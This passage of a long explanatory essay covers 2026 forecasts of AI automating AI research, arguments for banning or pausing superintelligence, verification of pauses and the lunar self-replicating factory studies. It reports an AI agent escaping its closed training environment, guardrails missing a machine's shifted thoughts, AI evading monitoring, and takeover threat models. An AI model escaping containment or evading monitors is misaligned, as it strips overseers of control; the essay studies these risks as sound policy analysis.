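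A narrower version of this argument still stands. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it even less. Mathematicians prove theorems largely to understand something, whereas an AI company mostly wants to know which training methods produce better models. Persistence and a wide knowledge of neighbouring fields help a lot with that. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, believes people could have invented the transformer two years earlier than they did.

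Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reached a similar view by a different argument in *Automating AI Research*. He asks whether AI research is more like discovering general relativity or building with Lego. He thinks AI cannot yet come up with radical new ideas, but that the field needs one only occasionally. Most progress comes from enlarging a system that works, seeing what breaks, and fixing it.

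I think the mathematics is better evidence about solving problems than about running a research programme. Checking a proof takes a computer little time or compute, but a training method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and finding out takes scarce compute. The agents in Salvaggio's experiment had trouble with the choices that a mathematician makes for the machine by posing a conjecture.

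Other objections have hardly been touched by these results, because a proof needs no new factory.

The supply of chips, slow shipping and the craft knowledge of chip-makers limit AI as much as they did before. Mathematics is a poor test of the argument about unwritten knowledge, because mathematicians write down more of their work than almost anyone else.

The claim that good ideas get harder to find also stands. When AI solves hundreds of old problems in a single year, it may have become a permanently faster source of discoveries, or it may be using up results that were within reach but that nobody had the patience to look for. Patel himself describes much of this progress as picking low-hanging fruit. Both explanations fit what has happened so far, but the first implies that the fast pace will continue and the second that it will slow.

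### Where informed people now stand

Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reports a 2025 survey in which 23 of 25 AI experts said that automating AI research could lead to an explosion. Saying that an explosion is possible is a weak claim, and the forecasts of 2026 are more informative because they give dates.

In November the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The same month, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project compared their expectations in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Patel's account of an even more urgent forecast by Christiano, an AI safety researcher.

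| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Clark, May 2026 | AI that could build its own successor without people | Over 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would choose over the best human ones | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
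| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government | One in three within a year |
| Erdil, November 2026 | An explosion that yields AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

The rows cover different events, so they contradict one another less than they may seem to. Erdil can put full automation at 2040 and still see a real chance of an explosion before 2029. Several forecasts, including Christiano's and the one by Lifland and colleagues for AI researchers, assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

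Clark's argument relies the most on gradual progress. He argues that AI already does most of the engineering in AI development and that the tasks it can complete alone keep getting longer. He did not expect a model to train its successor from start to finish in 2026, but thought a small demonstration was possible within a year or two. Patel's view changed more and in less time, largely because of the results in mathematics. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

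The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts even faster. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the project's 2025 scenario, a figure later raised to 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported almost no change in the forecasts. At that point Kokotajlo, who expected automation soonest, gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Three months later the whole group thought 2027 likely.

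The main cause was an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before and that AI accounted for most of the speed-up. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, the chance of such a large effect by November had been less than 4%. A surprise that large is a good reason to revise a forecast, but it also shows that the model was missing something, and the group could not say with confidence what it was. As Salvaggio points out, the estimate concerns one company, and Anthropic withheld the evidence that METR found most useful. The group's simpler extrapolations, which also use other trends, give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

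Erdil doubts that there will soon be a software-only singularity, in which AI's self-improvement runs away on a fixed pool of compute and real-world data. AI would have to keep finding ways to use those resources more efficiently, through many successive tenfold gains, before the improvements ran out. He thinks the evidence is too thin to give this more than a 10–20% chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%, and expects present weaknesses, such as the huge amount of data that models need in order to learn, to disappear quickly once AI does the research. They agree that the gap between their probabilities is not enormous and that either one is high enough to call for a plan.

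Much of the remaining dispute is about speed. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, observes that each of the usual claims about superintelligence combines a direction with a pace, and that a reader can accept the direction without the pace. The economics writer Noah Smith (2026) goes further in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* and doubts that the explosion is the right thing to argue about. In his introduction to Naam's article, he expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike with or without an intelligence explosion.

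Some of the disagreement should be settled soon. Kokotajlo predicts superintelligence in 2027. Erdil predicts that AI that year will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control a robot well enough to fold laundry about as fast as a person.

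## The case against building such machines

Erdil and Kokotajlo both think a runaway is likely enough to need a plan. One plan is not to start building such machines, but its supporters disagree about why, and so about what the law should do. Those who think the machines are wrong in themselves have reason to want a permanent ban, while a delay, with conditions for ending it, suits those who think they are only too dangerous at present. Other critics mainly object that a few companies are choosing for everyone, and could accept either a ban or a launch as long as the public had a say.

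### Reasons never to build them

In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. He was disturbed that users confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped to automate therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that what computers can do and what they ought to do are separate questions. He ruled out replacing people with machines in work that depends on respect, understanding and love between people. He also opposed projects with irreversible side effects that nobody can fully foresee, unless they met a need that nothing else could.

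Both of Weizenbaum's tests count against Moravec's plan to hand civilisation to machines, which he calls our "mind children". The plan treats a person as a set of functions that something else could perform better, and few decisions would be harder to reverse. Safety research cannot resolve the first objection, because Weizenbaum would object to the replacement even if the machines worked perfectly. But a factory on the Moon that copies itself would not replace anyone in a human relationship, so Weizenbaum's argument gives little reason to ban self-replication as such.

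Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, objected to self-replication. He had read Moravec's *Robot* and found it alarming. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an article in *Wired* in 2000, he singled out genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products could copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes only once, a replicator that escaped could become many. He also expected these technologies to require little more than knowledge, which small groups could obtain, whereas nuclear weapons require rare materials and large facilities.

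Joy proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and even the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. Ensuring compliance would require inspections like those devised for biological weapons, on a much larger scale. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to report colleagues who broke it.

Copying is most dangerous when a machine can find its own materials and energy, so engineers who worried about grey goo designed replicators that cannot. AI only partly fits Joy's description. Training a leading model takes enormous data centres, so governments can find the builders more easily than he feared. But the finished model is a set of files, and anyone who steals them can copy them and run the model on far less hardware. A ban on building leading models would therefore be easier to enforce than a ban on spreading them.

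### Reasons to wait

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, base their case on loss of control. Their argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is roughly as follows. Developers adjust billions of numbers until an AI system's outputs score well, rather than writing its goals directly, and the resulting aims may have little to do with the score. Evolution similarly selected people for passing on their genes, but people invented contraception. A superintelligent machine with almost any such aims would have a use for the matter and energy that people live on, and it would win a conflict. Engineers could not learn from this failure as they usually do, because nobody would survive it.

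*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a treaty that would stop the work everywhere. Powerful chips would be under international monitoring, and it would be illegal to own more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without that monitoring. As a last resort, governments would use force against a data centre that broke the rules. Despite its title, the book argues for waiting, possibly for generations, because its claim is about machines built with anything like present techniques and understanding.

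The argument has many steps, and evidence for one is not evidence for the next. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, extinction through catastrophe would require a hazardous process that has effects in the world, spreads, defeats attempts to stop it, and then overcomes the ability of scattered populations to survive and recover. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a far superior mind would find routes that nobody can list in advance. That may be true, but it makes their prediction very hard to test before the event.

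The case for delay can hold despite this criticism, because it does not depend on catastrophe being certain or on humans going extinct. People might permanently lose their influence over the future without any sudden disaster. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% could reasonably support a pause, but would need to be much more confident to support bombing a data centre in another country.

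Conitzer's reason to wait is instead that nobody can yet say clearly what recursive self-improvement would lead to. In October 2026, at an event held by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, he joined a working group assigned to list concrete, achievable conditions for going ahead. One person assigned to the group could not imagine any reasonable list and declined to take part. The rest spent two sessions filling a spreadsheet. The conditions ranged from fairly practical ones, such as fixing weaknesses in computer security, to abstract ones, such as a deep understanding of how to align advanced AI with the good of humanity. Another condition, which Conitzer thinks was meant seriously, was to make sure that the AI would not take over most of the universe by sending out space probes.

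He concluded that the members had different outcomes in mind. Self-improvement might stall and leave somewhat better AI, or it might take off, in which case he distinguished three levels.

- **Supercharged AI.** The system hacks computers and proves theorems far more easily than today's AI, but affects the physical world only through connections that already exist. Better computer security would help, including at laboratories that run without staff.
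- **AI that acts in the physical world.** It controls robot factories, builds more of them and perhaps launches probes, but its reasoning is still of a kind that people can follow.
- **AI beyond human concepts.** People watch the world change without understanding what is happening, and they could not give the AI useful guidance even if it asked.

The levels explain why the group's conditions varied so much. Secure software may be enough at the first level but almost irrelevant at the third. Informed people also disagree about which level to expect. Anthropic's essay on AI that builds itself says more intelligence cannot "turn a stranger into an old friend in a weekend", and Conitzer thinks it describes something below the third level, perhaps even below the second. Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story with hints of the third level, in which a machine's thoughts gradually shift into concepts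 of its own, so guardrails that look for dangerous thoughts miss them. Conitzer also mentions a case between levels, an AI that people cannot understand and that does not act directly. People might still build what it designs, as the characters in the 1997 film *Contact* build a device from alien plans.

Conitzer objects to the popular proposal to let AI do all the safety research so that people need not foresee the outcome. He welcomes help from AI but calls full automation a contradiction in terms, because building the system that takes over would itself be safety research, the last that people did. If they got it wrong, no person would be left in the process to correct it. He allows one possible exception, a system that faithfully simulates people and keeps consulting them, but nobody can build one.

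Conitzer wants clarity about these questions before anyone starts. Unlike a condition about computer security, clarity has no obvious test. Unless researchers can say how much understanding would be enough, a delay on these grounds could become a permanent ban that nobody argued for.

### Two developers with the same choice

A developer who would rather wait may still fear that a rival won't. In Conitzer's game, starting is worth 1 to the developer who does it and causes both developers r each in expected damage. If the damage is additive when both start, developer A's payoffs are as follows, and B's mirror them.

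| | B starts | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A starts | 1 − 2r | 1 − r |
| A holds back | −r | 0 |

In both columns, A gains 1 − r by starting, so starting is better whenever r is less than 1. But if both start, each gets 1 − 2r, and when r is more than 1/2 this is less than the 0 each would get if both held back. Between 1/2 and 1, the game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off. Below 1/2, both gain from starting. Above 1, starting harms even the developer who does it.

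If a second runaway adds no damage, both developers get 1 − r when both start, and the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma. If r is below 1, both prefer to start. If r is above 1, each does best by copying the other. This game is called a Stag Hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts.

Conitzer thinks the truth is probably between the two extremes. Suppose the second runaway adds a fraction a of the first one's damage. Then each developer gets 1 − (1 + a)r if both start, and the game depends on r as follows.

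| Extra damage from a second runaway | Both gain by starting | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt | Holding back is always best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it (a = 1) | r below 1/2 | r from 1/2 to 1 | Never | r above 1 |
| Half of it (a = 1/2) | r below 2/3 | r from 2/3 to 1 | r from 1 to 2 | r above 2 |
| None of it (a = 0) | r below 1 | Never | r above 1 | Never |

Each kind of game calls for a different policy. In a Stag Hunt, developers need only good evidence that their rivals have stopped, because then they want to stop too. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a developer who knows that its rival has stopped still gains by starting, so it must also face a penalty. With r = 3/4 the gain is 1/4, so any penalty larger than that would be enough if it were certain. Where holding back is always best, a developer only needs to believe the estimate of r.

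Conitzer compares the Stag Hunt to two tenants who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles and the house burns down, the other gains nothing by having abstained, so it can be an equilibrium for both to light them. He suggests that both might do so out of habit if they had always used tiny candles and then only large ones were for sale. AI companies are likewise used to everyone pressing ahead. But the game starts with no candles lit, which makes it easier to agree to hold back.

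### People who are not at the table

Both players in Conitzer's game benefit in return for the risk they take, but suppose a bystander suffers the same damage and gets no benefit. If r is 1/4 and the damage adds up, two developers who both start gain 1/2 each, while every bystander loses 1/2. The developers can be right about the risk and about their own gain, and still impose a loss on everyone else.

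This gives some support to the complaint of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. He resigned in September 2026 and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). The companies reply that bystanders would benefit too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Many people might accept some risk for that, but they would want a say in how much.

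OpenAI has accepted this in principle for years. In 2023, its *Governance of superintelligence* said that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds for AI systems, and admitted that the company did not know how to design a process for this. More recently, its *Introducing AI Futures* said that "no one company or oligopoly" should control the economy or the basic architecture of society, but neither statement gives anyone outside the company a veto.

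A public decision would not make the machines safer. A government might approve them for military advantage, and voters in one country cannot consent on behalf of people in another. This objection is therefore best combined with one of the others, since it settles who should decide but gives no reason to approve or reject the machines.

### What an inspector would look for

The earliest widely endorsed rule on the subject came from a conference that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, held at Asilomar in California in January 2017. One of the conference's 23 principles requires strict safety and control measures for AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly raise their quality or number. The principle therefore permits such systems, and an inspector could not check compliance until someone specified the measures. The word "designed" also leaves a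 gap, because a general-purpose model that happens to be good at AI research was not designed to improve itself.

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety and proposed a stricter rule, that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself, or create new systems of similar or greater ability, without explicit human approval and assistance. Their statement also called on governments to register large models and training runs.

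The Beijing rule covers what a system is able to do, so checking it would require tests of the system's abilities as well as records of what it has done. An evaluator could put a model on an isolated network and see whether it copies itself, which would prove the ability. A failed attempt would be inconclusive, because the model might have lacked a good method or held back. To check approval, an inspector could compare a signed record of every training run with the laboratory's use of chips and electricity. Such records would show that a person had agreed, but not that the person had understood what they were agreeing to.

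It is also hard to decide which kinds of self-improvement a rule should forbid. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) reports that some AI companies use the term for any feedback from AI into a better model, while others mean only fully autonomous improvement. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out that people have for years used each generation of models to write code for the next. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, calls the fully autonomous kind "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". Thickstun is describing AI in a supporting role, so the two may not disagree. A rule against everything Thickstun describes would stop ordinary work at every AI company. If the rule covered only what Aguirre fears, a laboratory could automate nearly everything and still comply by keeping one person in a token role.

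Anthropic said in June 2026 that it would expect to join a pause in which several well-funded laboratories, in more than one country, stopped verifiably under the same conditions. The laboratories would have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic considers this harder than nuclear arms control because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, the inputs to training have many ordinary uses, and whoever cheats might take the lead.

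Anthropic's example of successful verification is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which American and Soviet inspectors watched the other side destroy its missiles. The company says such arrangements took decades to build and that there is much less time now. Even this treaty collapsed in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of breaking it.

Inspectors could probably find a data centre big enough to train a leading model, but they would also need to know what its chips were doing. A company could stop training new models, keep serving customers, and quietly use part of the same building to test better training methods. Such hidden research matters most if self-improvement can accelerate out of control through software alone, because inspectors would then have no new construction to see.

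Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* has since proposed three measures: how much AI research AI systems do themselves, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its compute among uses. The company plans to host evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. This could work well for a company that wants others to believe it, but it would do nothing about a laboratory that refused to let evaluators in or kept a second project elsewhere.

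### A limit based on predicting text

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue that people must keep building smarter AI but should limit how capable it becomes relative to them. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

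OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which its chief scientist had proposed eight days earlier. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki argues that most AI methods draw on the intelligence produced by one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the word that actually comes next at position i, its average loss over N words is

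L = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln pᵢ

and its perplexity is e^L. (Real models predict pieces of words.) If the model gives every correct word a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing blindly among eight equally likely words. A lower number means better prediction.

One attraction of this measure is that it is a single number many laboratories already track. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures even though they help competitors see where the company stands. For the measure to work as a limit, developers would have to test their models on the same text. An outsider would also need access to each model as it was before any later training, because otherwise a company could report whatever number it liked. Constantin notes that the proposal leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, and what would happen if one did not.

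Four days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", but he sees three problems with using loss for this purpose. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives the details in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

First, loss measures only pretraining, in which a model learns from text. It does not reflect reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on a measure of general ability that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though it was the less able model, scoring 137 against o3's 149.

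Kaplan also worries that a developer could cheat by changing its training so that the loss looked worse while the model was just as capable, which would cost almost nothing. Finally, a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

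Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: a model's overall ability once training is complete, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last is the closest to what a rule on recursive self-improvement is meant to catch, because it would reveal a self-improving laboratory whatever training method the laboratory used. It is also the hardest to verify, because an outsider can test a finished model but can measure the speed-up only by estimating how fast the same laboratory would have moved without AI.

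### Whether restraint rewards the least careful

The standard reply to proposals for restraint is that careful developers would obey and careless ones would not. Amodei writes that not building AI might place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". Anthropic says that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. A company that paused alone would change which developer led, but would not start the wider deliberation that Anthropic wants.

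In Conitzer's game, the reply "they will do it anyway" is a good reason to join in only if joining in adds little danger. Suppose a careful developer puts r at 3/2, while a careless one puts it at 1/4 and will start regardless. If the damage from two runaways adds up, starting lowers the careful developer's payoff from −3/2 to −2, so it does better to hold back. If a second runaway adds no damage, starting raises its payoff from −3/2 to −1/2.

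In practice, companies usually also claim that their own lead would reduce the danger, because they would build safer machines and could use them to defend against others. The game leaves this out. The claim could be true, but only if a careful company could stay ahead and remain careful, and knew how to make its own machine safe. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that anyone knows how, and if they are right, it makes little difference who wins.

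Every developer can also tell itself that it is the careful one. If they all do, the argument leads them all to race, including those who would have stopped if the others had. Amodei seems to have recognized this problem. He still rejects the option of not building, but since September he has called on AI companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on the risks can keep up.

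The reply is a much better argument against one company stopping alone than against an agreement with inspections and penalties. It is uncertain how far such an agreement could reach, particularly between the United States and China, but people who are sure it would fail have little to test that political forecast against. There is at least a small precedent for stopping alone. By OpenAI's own account, it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from its closed training environment. OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost" and gives this as a reason for wanting shared rules.

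## Can machines make everything they are made of?

Rules against self-replicating machines are urgent only if somebody is close to building one. The machine von Neumann designed would copy itself from ready-made parts floating within its reach. Making those parts is harder. Engineers measure progress by closure, the share of its own parts, materials, energy and information that a self-replicating system can supply.

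### What a closed factory has to do

A factory has parts closure if it can make every part it contains, down to the last screw. It has energy closure if it can generate enough power, in the right form, to build a copy of itself, and information closure if it can direct all the work without outside help. *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), a chapter in the final report of NASA's 1980 summer study, uses roughly these definitions. A closed factory still takes in ore and sunlight, but it gathers them itself.

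The factory must also make enough parts and make them fast enough. If a copy needs 10,000 gears and the factory cuts 2,000 a year, the copy will take at least five years, however capable the other machines are.

Filling one gap can open others. A factory that cannot make gears needs a gear-cutting machine, which has parts of its own, and some of those may need further machines. Suppose a factory has N kinds of part, that making each kind requires on average m new kinds, and that each of those requires m more. The full list then has

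N(1 + m + m² + …) = N/(1 − m)

kinds of part, provided m is less than 1. If N is 1,000, the list grows to 2,000 when m is 0.5 and to 10,000 when m is 0.9. If m is 1 or more, the list never ends and the factory cannot reach closure.

The world's industry shows that the list of machines needed to make other machines can end, because its machines and workers together make every kind of machine there is. Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro, two engineers whose work the NASA study used, similarly argued that because all existing machines contain a finite number of kinds of part, a finite number of machines can make those parts. This is a sound argument that a set of machines can make all its own parts, but that set might be as large as the world economy. According to the NASA study, nobody knows the minimum size.

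### Why 95% closure can still mean dependence

Suppose a 100-tonne factory can make 95% of its own mass, and its owner wants a hundred copies. The owner will have to import

100 copies × 100 tonnes × 0.05 = 500 tonnes.

Shipping a hundred complete factories would take 10,000 tonnes, so the owner saves 95% of the freight. But if the imports stop, the factory can't finish any more copies once its stock runs out, because the imported 5% may be the chips that control the machines and the bearings they turn on.

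Mass is therefore useful for estimating transport costs, but it is a poor measure of independence. Imports must also grow with the number of factories. After ten yearly doublings there would be 1,023 copies, which would have needed 5,115 tonnes of imports, about half of it in the last year. Designers of safe replicators deliberately rely on this kind of dependence.

Raw materials raise a similar problem. The NASA team calculated how many kilograms of lunar soil a factory must process for each kilogram of new factory. For an element n, the amount is

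Rₙ = Oₙ / (Eₙ × Iₙ)

where Oₙ is the element's share of the factory's mass, Iₙ its share of the soil, and Eₙ the fraction that the factory manages to extract, which the team took to be 93%. Lunar soil is 6.8% aluminium but has only 14.4 parts per million of copper. If a factory is 10% aluminium and 1% copper, the aluminium requires about 1.6 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory, and the copper about 750. Since the factory can extract all its elements from the same soil, the scarcest one sets the total.

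| Assumed composition of the factory | Elements needed | Soil per kilogram for full closure |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's lunar design | 18 | 45 kg |
| Average US use of materials other than fuel, 1968 | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| Broader US industrial use, 1972–1976 | 84 | 2,984 kg |

In all three cases, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil would be enough for 90% closure. Freitas and Zachary (1981), who worked on the study, concluded that it might be cheaper to stop at 90–95% and import the rest. The alternative is to avoid scarce elements in the design, as the lunar factory does by using aluminium wire insulated with spun basalt.

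These figures cover elements only. Beach sand contains the silicon for a computer chip, but a shovel and a furnace will not make one.

### NASA's lunar factory

NASA's interest began with a workshop in 1979. Freitas and Merkle recount that its members considered making a million tonnes of solar cells on the Moon, starting with 100 tonnes of machinery. Ordinary machinery would take 6,000 years, while machinery that copied itself would take less than 20. The leaders of NASA's 1980 study still meant to avoid full self-replication because they considered it too controversial. NASA's head, Robert Frosch, insisted that the study include it, and four participants formed a team to work on it.

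The team described two factories. One would build three complete copies of itself and then switch to making useful products. After three generations there would be 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 factories. The other would grow outward from a 100-tonne "seed", a disc 120 metres across.

Five robots would pave the ground for the disc by melting lunar soil with focused sunlight. Others would dig soil from a circular pit around the disc's edge and return the waste to the pit as landfill. Inside the disc, chemical plants would separate the elements, a fabrication sector would cast parts and finish them with lasers, and robots would assemble the parts into machines. A roof of solar cells would supply power.

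| Part of the seed | Estimated mass, tonnes |
|---|---|
| Chemical processing | 15.3–76.4 |
| Solar roof | 22 |
| Fabrication of parts | 0.1–20.4 |
| Paving robots | 12 |
| Assembly, storage and repair | 6.1–7.2 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 |
| Central computer | 2.2 |
| Navigation beacons | 1 |
| Total | 63–146 |

The team chose 100 tonnes partly because about four Apollo missions could have carried that much, and partly because some of the chemical equipment would not work on a much smaller scale. It assumed a replication time of one year, then checked that the design was consistent with it. The least certain mass is that of the fabrication sector, which would have to make the parts. Its highest estimate is about 150 times the lowest, and the chapter leaves the sector's electronics to a separate paper.

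After a year for unpacking, doubling every year would give 512 factories by the tenth year, together able to make 51,200 tonnes of goods or machinery a year. The study's table gives 12,367 factories and over 1.2 million tonnes a year if all the factories help to build each new one. This looks too high, because nine years of growth would multiply the seed by only e⁹, or about 8,100, even if every part started work the moment it was complete. The replication time affects the result far more than this apparent error does. If copying took two years instead of one, the multiple would fall from 8,100 to 90.

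The study concluded that full closure was possible in principle but that partial closure might be more practical in the near term. Earlier designs for space factories that did not replicate had reached 90–96% closure by mass. Earth would supply the rest as "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. One such design, on the National Space Society's website, has a factory that produces about 100,000 tonnes a year. Of this, 4,400 tonnes come from Earth, because the Moon lacks the material or the component is too hard to make in space. Information closure could also be partial, with people on Earth operating the machines by remote control.

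A later plan, *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017), is cheaper to begin. It starts with equipment that cannot fully replicate itself and works up in steps to full closure. Rockets would land as little as 12 tonnes over about 20 years, and people would operate the robots from Earth until the robots could run themselves. The industry would end with at least 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 humanoid robots.

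NASA never funded the lunar factory. The team had proposed to develop it through four phases, which are still a useful measure of progress.

- **Phase A.** A robot assembles a copy of itself from ready-made sections and gives it the program. The copy then has to do the same.
- **Phase B.** The robot also assembles useful products from parts that people supply.
- **Phase C.** People supply only metal bars, sheets and similar stock, and the machines make the parts.
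- **Phase D.** The machines start from soil and ore.

### What people gave the machines in experiments

The experimental machines that assemble copies of themselves cannot make the parts. The best-known machine that makes parts cannot assemble itself.

**Penrose's blocks.** In the late 1950s the British geneticist Lionel Penrose built flat wooden blocks that sat in a row in a tray. When he shook the tray, loose blocks bumped into one another without joining. If he added a pair already hooked together, its tilt made neighbouring blocks hook together in the same way. *From Idea to Reality* explains that the builders of such early machines were partly interested in the origin of life, so it made sense to start with simple units that combine. The blocks show how a pattern can spread, but not how a machine could make its own parts, because Penrose supplied the finished blocks, the first pair and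 the shaking.

**Self-reproducing cubes.** In 2005 Victor Zykov and colleagues at Cornell University built robots from cubes about 10 centimetres wide. Each cube could swivel along a diagonal cut and grip its neighbours with electromagnets. A tower of four cubes bent over, picked up more cubes and stacked them into a second tower in about two and a half minutes. The researchers supplied every cube complete with its motor, magnets and computer chip, placed new cubes where the robot could reach them, and powered the robot through the table. This experiment is close to Phase A.

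**RepRap.** The British engineer Adrian Bowyer started the RepRap project in 2005 to design a cheap 3D printer that could print parts for more printers. By 2008, a RepRap printer had printed the plastic parts for a working copy of itself. It could make about half of its own parts, or less if nuts and bolts are counted. People supplied the motors, electronics, metal rods and plastic, and assembled the copy. RepRap does some of the work of Phase C but lacks the robot from Phase A.

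**Xenobots.** In 2021 Sam Kriegman and colleagues made clumps of a few thousand frog skin cells that swam by beating tiny hairs. In a dish of loose cells, the clumps pushed others into piles, and large enough piles grew into new swimmers within days. A computer search found a C-shaped body that extended the line to as many as four generations. The researchers supplied fresh living cells, which were much more complicated than anything the xenobots did with them.

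**Robots that absorb parts.** In 2025 Philippe Wyder and colleagues at Columbia University showed robots made of bars that lengthen, shorten and join at their magnetic ends. A pyramid of bars picked up another bar, used it like a walking stick and moved downhill about two-thirds faster. Each bar came with its own motors, battery and electronics. By Freitas and Zachary's definitions, this is "growth", an increase in a machine's own mass, rather than "replication", the manufacture of a complete copy.

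**Robot assembly lines.** Freitas and Zachary also describe a factory that the Japanese company Fanuc planned to open in 1980, in which robots would make other robots with 100 people supervising. Within five years, the factory was to need less than a tenth of the usual workforce for its output. Denain and Rivière (2026) report in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that robotic arms already help to manufacture other robots. Humanoid robots are further behind. Most of those on sale can't do much useful work, and people buy them mainly for research or marketing. Outside suppliers still provide the motors, gears, sensors and chips, and people run the factories. These lines reduce the human labour needed for each robot, but they don't increase the share of their own parts that robots make.

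### Why chips are the hardest part

Precision gears are scarce, but other parts are harder for a self-replicating factory to make. A humanoid robot needs 20 to 40 "reducers", gear units that lower a motor's speed and increase its turning force. Denain and Rivière calculate that the world's output of reducers would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other buyers used them. But they expect output to grow quickly, because makers work to tolerances of micrometres and need no clean rooms.

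Chip makers work in nanometres, which are thousandths of a micrometre. They start with silicon that is about 99.9999999% pure and put it through many hundreds of steps, almost any of which can ruin it. If a process has 1,000 steps and each leaves 99.9% of the chips undamaged, only 37% survive.

The equipment is harder still to copy. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns. Each weighs about 180 tonnes, more than NASA's entire seed, and has over 100,000 parts from thousands of suppliers. The machines also contain chips, so a factory would need chips before it could make its own. The chip-makers' unwritten craft knowledge is another obstacle.

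Designers can avoid part of the problem by using simpler chips. NASA's team estimated that its seed would need about 2 gigabytes of memory to operate and 34 gigabytes to store its own description, which is less than many cheap phones hold. Older production methods could make chips with that much memory. But an AI system able to diagnose faults and redesign machines would need far better chips, so making all its own parts would be harder for a factory that relied on AI instead of human engineers.

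Chips are so light that a factory on the Moon could easily import them. A factory can therefore have high closure by mass and still depend completely on industry elsewhere for them.

### How fast robots could multiply

A whole industrial economy can make its own chips, even if a small factory cannot. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Hadshar and Davidson estimated that such an economy could copy itself about once a year with present physical technology, once AI did all the thinking and robots did all the physical work. They estimated that much later, molecular machines might do it in days or weeks, but this is far more speculative because nobody has built such machines.

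Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar figure from official data on what 402 American industries bought from one another in 2017. The method relies on a growth model that von Neumann developed. In simplified form,

x = Ax + gBx

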